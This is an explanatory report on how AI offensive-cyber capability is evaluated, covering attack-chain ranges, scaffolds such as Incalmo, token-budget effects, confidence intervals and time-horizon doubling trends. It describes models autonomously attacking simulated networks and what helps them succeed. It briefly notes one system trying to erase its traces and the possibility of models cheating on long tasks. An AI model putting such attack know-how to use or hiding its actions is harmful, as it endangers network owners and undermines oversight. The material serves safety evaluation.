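The amount of information mattered more than depth. When Kimi-K3 received only the objective and the entry point's address, it completed 15.4% of the chains. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and adding the services, flaws and login details raised it to 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest of the four, went from 4.5% to 6.6% and then to 23.5%.

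These results support the argument for longer tests, because short tests often supply the information that helped the models most. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from skipping the search. The flaws were public, so being given a flaw's name may also have let a model draw on training data about how to exploit it.

Network size had a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues added machines that were not part of the attack chain, increasing the number visible to the agent from about 7 to about 50. Every model's success rate fell by roughly ten percentage points. Kimi-K3's fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. In the largest networks, the median attempt by both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an hour or slightly longer, so the time limit may explain some of the decline.

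RangeBench covers many more networks than a handmade range. But it includes only one attempt for each combination of model, network and level of information, so it can't show how consistently a model would solve a particular network. Its chains also have no branches, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose between routes.

### What went wrong in 2025

*Incalmo*, a study of older models by Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), shows in more detail how multi-step attacks fail. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers each, including one modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. An attack succeeded if it obtained at least one important machine or set of data. The best existing system tested, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own commands, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks.

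To find out why, Singer and colleagues compared the records of a smaller group of attempts with worked solutions. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and network. One system tried to erase its traces from the attacker's own computer. Even when the models chose a relevant task, they often carried it out incorrectly, and when they failed to take over a machine, they could not see any of the weaknesses behind it.

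The models also had trouble keeping track of useful information. In one attempt, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, all of which the model had to read before its next decision. Singer and colleagues thought such clutter probably made it harder for the models to keep to a plan.

They then built Incalmo, a system that leaves the planning to the model and gives most of the other work to ordinary software. The model chooses a task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and a specialised program carries it out. A database stores what the programs find, so the model can look up facts as needed. Another program works out which routes are open.

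Incalmo, using the same Sonnet 4 model, succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks when they used Incalmo.

The contrast supports the view that planning, memory and reliable execution matter in addition to knowledge of individual attacks. It also means a low score on a long chain can reflect a poor scaffold as much as a weak model. Incalmo's score doesn't measure the model alone either, because its programs came with working attacks for known flaws. Newer models need less of this help. Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 2026 with a simple loop and general-purpose tools.

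### The case for short tests

Long tests are scarce and use many tokens. In spring 2026, AISI had only two ranges, and when it later compared open-weight and closed models, it treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had many more narrow tasks. Five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks in that comparison used at most 875 million tokens, while ten attempts at a single network, "The Last Ones", could use a billion.

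Scores from a small number of attempts are also uncertain. If a model finishes 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" twice in ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of expert-level narrow tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" as 3 of 10. A difference of one completion is too small to show which model is better at long attacks.

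Building ranges automatically could make long tests more common. RangeFactory took an average of 16 minutes to set up a candidate range and complete the first check. But its ranges are much simpler than those experts build by hand, and each attempt still costs money.

One difficult step can also hide a model's skill at later steps, as happened with the early version of Mythos Preview in "Cooling Tower". A newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

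Testers can reduce this problem by dividing a long task into smaller ones. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes how Cybench does this. A challenge might have separate questions about finding leaked login details, spotting unsafe code, building the attack and recovering the flag. In one mode, the model works without these questions, and in another they guide it through the challenge. The guided version shows more clearly which skill the model lacks, but it also does some of the model's planning, so a tester who wants to measure both individual skills and planning needs both versions.

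Short tests are also a better guide to some kinds of misuse, because a person can do the planning. The model described earlier, which is 95% reliable at each step, completes only 19% of 32-step chains on its own. But it would fail at an average of 1.6 steps per chain (32 × 0.05), so a skilled attacker who could repair each failure would need to step in only once or twice per attack. The completion rate would greatly understate how useful the model is to them.

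In *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that GPT-5.5 could help highly skilled experts with precise, narrow parts of their work. An inexperienced attacker, however, might not recognise a failed step or know what to do next, and so depends on the model to carry the attack from one step to the next. This is why CyScenarioBench focuses on attackers with little skill.

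## How have models scored, and how much depends on budget and number of runs?

In spring 2026, models began to finish AISI's first two ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". The table lists the results roughly in the order AISI reported them. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different points in its development. The fourth column gives the range of true completion rates consistent with each result on "The Last Ones".

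| Reported | Model | "The Last Ones" | 95% interval | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10, average 16 steps | 0–28% | not finished |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10, average 22 steps | 11–60% | not finished |
| April–May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | not finished |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, second result | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | not finished |
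| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |

The April figures come from AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, and the May figures from its later post on the pace of cyber progress. Digital Watch reported the earlier GPT-5.5 result. AISI may have repeated the test before May or tested a different version of the model. The Decoder calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber in a chart caption in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

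Later models got further. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a chart that AISI published in July 2026 shows GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing "The Last Ones". The chart shows average steps over ten attempts, so it doesn't show how often either model finished. By December, AISI had moved on to the harder Zero Energy range.

### What ten attempts can establish

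A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts could have a true completion rate well above or below 30%. By chance, a model that would finish 15% or 50% of a thousand attempts might also finish 3 of 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a tester repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

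The intervals in the table use the Wilson method, which suits small samples. For an observed share p from n attempts, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. The range of 7% to 65% given earlier for the same result comes from a more cautious method.

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap between 31% and 60%. If both had the same true completion rate, the nine successes in 20 attempts would still split 6 to 3, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the results on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence for it. The "Cooling Tower" results add some support, but if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there, a 3 to 0 split would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

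The evidence that models improved in spring 2026 is much stronger. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had given six models a combined 40 attempts at "The Last Ones" with the full 100 million tokens, and none finished. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint then finished 3 of 10. If all seven models had been equally capable, the chance that all three successes would come from Mythos Preview was about 0.6%. The newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 together finished 9 of another 20. Luck can't plausibly explain this difference between the older and newer models, although it could explain how the newer ones rank against each other.

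The average number of steps also depends heavily on a few attempts. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, but most of that difference came from its three completed attempts. Its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. One fewer completed attempt would have lowered Mythos Preview's average by more than a step.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. If the two checkpoints had finished 30 and 60 of 100 attempts, their intervals would be 22–40% and 50–69%, which do not overlap. AISI puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at $85, so at that price 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the cost grows with every additional model, range and budget tested.

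A confidence interval here reflects only random variation between attempts. Even a thousand attempts at "The Last Ones" would measure performance on one network with one set of weaknesses, so a rise from 30% to 60% there doesn't mean that the model can break into twice as many networks.

### Success and the token budget

The completion rates in the table also depend on the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI found that completions required at least 30 million, so a tester who ran the same models but stopped every attempt at 10 million would have missed the spring improvement in completions.

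Researchers call this effect inference scaling, where inference means running a trained model. A model can often do better when it uses more tokens on a problem, because it can try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported a joint study of how budget affects scores. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks, with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. The older models soon stopped improving as the budget grew, often because they lost track of earlier work or could not recover from a failure. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

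AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent. Each doubling of the budget therefore added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from one doubling, and a sets the starting level. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the model would need another 5.6 doublings to reach 60%, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. The gains must stop once the success rate reaches 100%, and they may stop much earlier on a task that the model cannot solve at all.

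A small budget can also make a model look unable to do a task that it does reliably with a larger one. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest narrow tasks in every attempt but was unreliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

Mythos Preview was still improving on "The Last Ones" when its attempts reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. The rates of 30% and 60% are therefore estimates for one budget, and both checkpoints might do better with a larger one. Much older models are less likely to benefit. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's progress on the range levelled off early, while the newest models improve steeply past a million tokens.

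### Where more tokens stop helping

AISI's wider study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends beyond cyber tasks by gradually raising the token budget on benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. An increase to 5 million tokens raised performance on the mathematics and academic tasks by about 22%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

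AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. An agent attacking a network quickly finds out whether a password works or whether it has gained control of a machine, and can use the result to choose its next action. A model giving medical advice in a test gets no such feedback, so it may use more tokens without learning that its answer was wrong.

The study also compared the number of tokens needed with the time a skilled person would take. For each of 78 AISI cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a US non-profit that measures AI abilities, the researchers found the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. Tasks that take people longer generally required more tokens. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work, though the variation around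 this trend was large. The trend means that a fixed token budget usually cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that long attack chains are meant to test.

Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so raising the budget tends to widen the measured gap between them. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, and a rising average can hide these losses.

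*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more limited picture. Ruiloba Portilla did the analysis during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed limiting the computing power developers may use to train models. He wanted to know whether developers could get around such limits by using more computing power for inference instead.

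Ruiloba Portilla used public results from four benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert questions in many subjects, and reasoning over long documents. He grouped the results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with the number of tokens, then levelled off or fell. This happened for models from every release period, although newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

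This partly agrees with AISI's findings, because a logarithmic curve already has diminishing returns, with each equal gain taking twice as many tokens as the one before. The findings differ on whether the gains soon stop altogether, but the two methods measure somewhat different things. AISI gave the same model progressively larger budgets and counted a task as solved from the moment of success, so its curves could not fall. Ruiloba Portilla compared different models, and those that used the most tokens were not always the best.

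His benchmarks also contained no cyber tasks, and he did not study the effect of repeated attempts. His results are a good reason to doubt that unlimited tokens would make any model succeed at any task, but they are weak evidence about where the limit lies on a cyber range, where an agent can test its ideas against the network.

One of his comparisons supports AISI's finding that the benefit depends on the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, but used about nine times as much computing power to train the larger one. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. It generally gained more on harder benchmarks, while the smaller model did as well or better on some of the easier ones.

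### What one success costs

Cost per success combines the budget and the completion rate in one figure. It usually falls and then rises as the budget grows.

The earlier example of Model A covered only the falling side of the curve. Suppose another model makes ten attempts at a range, at $0.85 per million tokens. Five would succeed, after 20, 30, 35, 50 and 90 million tokens, and the other five never would. The result depends on how many tokens the tester allows per attempt.

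| Limit per attempt | Successes | Tokens used in total | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 1 | 245 million | $208 | $208 |
| 40 million | 3 | 365 million | $310 | $103 |
| 50 million | 4 | 435 million | $370 | $92 |
| 100 million | 5 | 725 million | $616 | $123 |
| 200 million | 5 | 1,225 million | $1,041 | $208 |

The cheapest way to get a success is to stop each attempt at 50 million tokens and start again. Raising the limit to 100 million produces one more success for an extra $246, which is poor value if a fresh attempt would do as well. The extra success is still useful to a tester, because it raises the completion rate from 40% to 50%. AISI recommends finding the lowest point of the cost curve to avoid overspending, but the budget at that point may be too small to measure the model's full ability.

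With few attempts, it is uncertain which token limit has the lowest cost per success. If the attempt that succeeded at 50 million tokens had taken 55 million, the cost per success at the 50-million limit would have been $123, and the cheapest limit in the table would have been 40 million.

Unreliable models can also be worth measuring if they are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At that price, a model could fail 98% of the time and still cost about $60 per success. But in a test of ten attempts, it would have about an 82% chance of failing all ten, and the tester would then record a completion rate of zero and have no cost per success to report.

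Costs of this size are low compared with the cost of an expert's time, although running a whole test suite is more expensive. In the March study, an average attempt at one of AISI's narrow tasks cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost about $4,750. Help Net Security reports that the median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so these figures are also close to the cost of a typical success.

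Newer models can also lower the cost by using fewer tokens. In Irregular's tests on real products, GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

### New scaffolds and new checkpoints

A score can rise when testers change the scaffold but not the model, as it did when Singer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 their Incalmo system.

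The scaffold also affects how much a model gains from a larger budget. In the March study, AISI used compaction so that the models could keep track of more of their work. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain the whole difference.

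A tester can separate the two by running both models in both scaffolds. Suppose an old model in an old scaffold finishes 10% of attempts, and a new model in a new scaffold finishes 50%. The missing combinations might look like this:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 20% | 50% |

The new scaffold alone adds 20 points, and the new model alone adds 10. Together they add 40, because the new model makes better use of the new scaffold than the old model does. Neither the model nor the scaffold alone accounts for the whole rise from 10% to 50%.

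Testers have to choose between a fixed setup and one tuned to each model. A fixed setup lets them compare models over time, but may underestimate all of them. For its long-running series on narrow tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens, and accepts that the results understate what models can do. Tuning the setup gives a better estimate of the most each model can do, but makes it harder to say why a score changed.

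Two scores for "Mythos Preview" may come from different checkpoints, so readers need to know which checkpoint produced each. AISI received the newer version after its April report, and warned that later versions of a model can noticeably change estimates of what the best models can do. A result from before a model's release may also come from a different version than the one customers use.

AISI's results on "The Last Ones" avoid some of these problems. AISI used the same 32-step chain, gave the newest models ten attempts each, and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in both its April and July comparisons. The rise in scores since April therefore most likely comes from changes in the models, although small changes to the setup may also have contributed.

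### AgentCyberRange and the variation between attempts

A larger set of networks shows how much results can vary from one attempt to the next. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two kinds of task. The first used 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, some of which the researchers had added. The second tested post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after gaining a foothold, such as obtaining wider rights and moving to other machines. It used eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts.

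In the company networks, each model received only the address of the entry point and had to take over as many machines as it could. Software checked the machines for evidence of takeover. Liu and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each network, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per attempt. They ran most models in the developer's own scaffold, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and used Claude Code for two models that lacked one. Each score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

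| Model and scaffold | Single attempt | Average of three attempts | Solved at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

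GPT-5.5 leads on every measure, but the ranking of the other models depends on the number of attempts. Qwen-3.7-Max comes second and GLM-5.1 third on a single attempt, but Opus 4.7 ranks above both when scores are averaged over three attempts. Kimi-2.6's single-attempt score is more than twice its average. The comparison with Opus 4.7 is also less certain because it refused to continue in 12 attempts, and Liu and colleagues excluded those attempts from its score.

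The last two columns show how much repetition helped. GPT-5.5 solved 43.9% of targets at least once in three attempts. It would have solved 68% (1 − 0.683³) if every attempt on every target had an independent 31.7% chance of success, and only 31.7% if it had solved the same targets each time. Repeated attempts therefore made up for some failures, but many targets remained unsolved after all three.

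Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt to exploit a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool, but in another attempt wrote its own program for the same service and took over the machine. A tester who saw only one of these attempts could have concluded either that the model was able to exploit the service or that it wasn't.

Results on the web applications were similarly unstable. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws in at least one of its three attempts, but it found 14 of those 31 only once. It also did worse on flaws further from the starting page, finding 35% of those two interactions away and 11% of those six away.

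Most machines in the company networks were decoys outside the attack chain. Models were poor at choosing which machines to investigate and wasted many steps on ones that could not advance the attack. A map of the network gave several models little help, but more specific hints, including the known flaws, raised GPT-5.5's average from 31.7% to 46.3%. Jiang and colleagues also found that a map helped less in RangeBench than details of the services and their weaknesses.

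Models also failed to use the access they had already gained. In one network, the intended route began with a company wiki that held login details for the next system. Models took over the machine running the wiki but did not search the wiki thoroughly, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold built for security testing, also failed this task, which suggests that a specialised scaffold doesn't necessarily make up for a model's lack of planning.

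More time might have raised the scores, since GLM-5.1's attempts lasted 111 minutes on average, close to the two-hour limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets or better tools could also raise them. By the end of 2026, GPT-5.5 was two generations behind OpenAI's newest models, so its results are a poor estimate of how current models would do on the same networks.

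## What is a cyber time horizon, and what does its doubling time mean?

A completion rate describes one network and stops being useful once every new model finishes that network. To follow progress over several years, testers need a scale that still works after they replace the tests. A time horizon provides one because it measures tasks by how long they take people to do. A model that can usually do tasks that take an expert two hours has a longer horizon than one that can manage only ten-minute tasks, even if the two models took different tests.

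METR developed the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). AISI and other groups have since applied it to narrow cyber tasks.

### How testers calculate a horizon

The tester first finds out how long a human expert needs for each task, either by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate. The model then attempts every task several times. Success rates usually fall as the tasks get longer, and the tester fits a curve to them. METR uses a logistic curve:

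P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that an expert completes in time t, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. The number b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from five hours to ten.

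The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, the exponential term has to equal one quarter, which happens when b(ln h − ln t) = ln 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5. The next table compares two models that both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time for the task | Success when b = 1 | Success when b = 0.5 |
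|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

The two models have the same 50% horizon, but the first succeeds more often on short tasks and the second on long ones. An attacker who could make many attempts at a 16-hour task would do better with the second.

AISI focuses on the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in AISI's narrow suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model's 50% horizon would be 64 minutes if b were 1 and more than four hours if b were 0.5, so a reader who compares an 80% horizon from one study with a 50% horizon from another can be wrong by a large factor.

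A horizon is also easy to confuse with the time an agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, points out. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra was slower on the same task, so its longer runs are not a sign of greater ability. A horizon would measure the task by the hours an expert needs, regardless of the model's speed.

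### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure the pace of progress, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/D)

If a 16-minute horizon doubled every 8 months, it would double one and a half times in a year and reach about 45 minutes. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would double about two and a half times and reach about 94 minutes. After two years, the horizon would be a little over two hours at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

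Errors in the doubling time therefore matter more for long extrapolations than errors in the starting horizon. In its 2025 paper, METR illustrated this using OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes on software tasks. With a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay this by only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

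Each doubling also adds more expert work than the last. Going from 8 to 16 minutes adds 8 minutes, and going from 8 to 16 hours adds a full working day. Neither step necessarily doubles the harm an attacker could do, because harm depends on which systems the extra work lets the attacker reach.

### AISI's changing estimates

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. The UK government published the figure in December, for "some cyber tasks" only, in the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The estimated doubling time was the same for the 50% and 80% horizons. The two horizons grow at the same rate when b stays constant from one model to the next, so the best models seem to have managed longer tasks without much change in how sharply their success rate fell as task length increased.

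By February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

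If the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from AISI's figure of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it would have reached about 45 minutes in April 2026. In mid-2026, AISI put the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with the same token limit. The best models were apparently well above the trend, though the comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line and the newest horizons are very uncertain.

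AISI fitted the trend to only a few models, so it repeated the calculation with each one left out in turn. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, a 16-minute horizon would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes in a year. The check is good evidence that no single model produced the trend, but it can't detect an error that affects all the models, such as a wrong human time for an important task.

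### Why the newest models have no precise horizon

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly every task, the results don't show the task length at which its success rate would begin to fall, and a horizon of 20 hours may fit them about as well as one of 200.

This happened to AISI's narrow suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt within the token limit, and GPT-5.5 nearly did the same. AISI measured the uncertainty by recalculating the horizons on 1,000 random samples of the tasks and attempts, and the upper ends of the resulting ranges were very high for both models. The suite was saturated at its longest tasks, so AISI could tell that both models had long horizons but couldn't tell how long they were.

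Repeated success on six tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model could reliably solve only 80% of all tasks of this kind, and AISI had picked its six at random, there would still be about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that the model could reliably solve all six. More attempts at the same six would not reduce this uncertainty, and AISI acknowledges that a larger set of long tasks could move the estimates in either direction.

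Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. With the limit, a new model may have a longer horizon because it solves tasks that earlier models could not solve with any number of tokens, or because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens and so finishes more of them within the limit.

The human times may also be wrong, since most are experts' estimates. If all of them were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would not change. An error only in the times for long tasks would change it. For example, a horizon that rises from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 20 months doubles four times, or once every five months. If the "four-hour" tasks really take two hours, it doubled only three times, or once every 6.7 months. AISI's human times are least certain for the tasks that most influence the newest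 horizons. Cheating would distort the trend in a similar way if models did it mainly on long tasks.

In its general notes on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) says that many comparisons with human ability stop being useful as models become very good. METR also recommends reporting a plain score only when extra spending makes little difference to it, but on cyber tasks extra spending makes a large difference.

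### How the token budget changes the trend

In the main update since May 2026, AISI recalculated its horizons with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the best models' rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 (4.7 ÷ 1.6), though this is only an illustration, since the 4.7 months covers an earlier set of models. AISI concluded that the doubling time depends partly on the test's budget and isn't a fixed property of progress in AI.

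The 14-hour figure probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks AISI had tested, since the longest task in its suite in May was 12 hours long. The exact number of hours is therefore less certain than the finding that the horizon grows several times over with a larger budget.

### What other researchers found

Sean Peters, then an independent researcher, published an early estimate of time horizons for cyber tasks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025). He applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found that horizons had doubled about every five months and that the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes.

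*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, published two months earlier, used results from Cyber Apocalypse, a CTF competition in March 2025 with many human participants. It put the 50% horizon at about one hour of a median participant's time, about ten times Peters's figure. The two studies used different tasks and agents, but part of the gap is probably due to whose solve times they used. Peters based many of his estimates on Cybench, which records how long the first team took to solve each challenge. If the fastest team needs six minutes and a typical expert needs thirty, a model that solves the challenge gets credit for a six-minute task. In a discussion of his results, Peters agreed that this could have lowered his horizons considerably.

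He listed further weaknesses in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), including that each model made only one attempt per task. His work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, as he describes on the page for one of his grants, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus then ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts.

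Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. The increase from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to three hours in 2026 is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every ten months, which is consistent with the 9.8-month figure.

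The best horizon in Lyptus's study was about thirty times the six minutes Peters reported less than a year earlier. A doubling time of five months would account for only a small part of that increase, so most of it must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and the way the models were run. Horizons from different studies therefore can't be joined into one trend.

Lyptus also found that the token budget strongly affects the horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget rose from two million to ten million tokens. That gain equals ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. Open models were about 5.7 months, or one doubling, behind closed ones, so their horizons were about half as long.

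The next table compares the estimates. METR's first figure comes from its 2025 paper. AISI calculated the second from METR's later results at 80% success, excluding Mythos Preview. Including it would shorten that doubling time to 4.0 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
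| METR, 2025 paper | software | 7.2 months | 3.2 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | cyber | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, since late 2024 | cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, since late 2024 | software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The three doubling-time estimates that start in 2024 range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, although the groups used different tasks and human times, so the rapid growth is unlikely to be an artifact of AISI's suite. But the studies are not fully independent, because the groups tested many of the same models under limited budgets. The agreement with METR also suggests that much of the improvement on cyber tasks comes from general progress in writing and running software, since cyber and software work share many skills.

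Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time falls from 9.8 to 5.7 months when the years before 2024 are left out. A shorter doubling time in a new report can therefore reflect a change in the period covered as well as better models.

### Why the curve is neither a prediction nor a law

AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model of past results and warns that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve summarises how fast horizons grew but does not include the causes of that growth, such as larger training runs or better training methods, so it gives no reason to expect the same pace if those causes change.

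Progress was faster than both of AISI's doubling-time estimates implied. AISI replaced the eight-month figure after about three months, and the next two leading models exceeded the 4.7-month trend. Anyone who had used these estimates as forecasts in February 2026 would have expected the spring's results considerably later.

The pace could also change again. METR's 2025 paper says AI will likely automate much of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would make horizons grow faster. It also notes that a system able to do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system appeared. Growth could also slow if each further gain required much more computing power.

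*The Customer Is the Builder* uses such a curve more carefully, with METR's software horizons. The paper fits the trend only to models released before a chosen date, then compares it with later models. It also leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, following METR's own rule, and presents the dates at which the trend reaches a working week or month as extrapolations. If the later models fit the trend, that would show that the trend had held for a while, but not that it would continue.

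### From narrow tasks to whole attacks

AISI calculates its horizons only from narrow tasks, because the two ranges it had in May 2026 were too few to fit a curve. The doubling time therefore describes progress on self-contained problems, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. It doesn't directly measure whether a model can find its way through a network or keep track of a plan over 32 steps.

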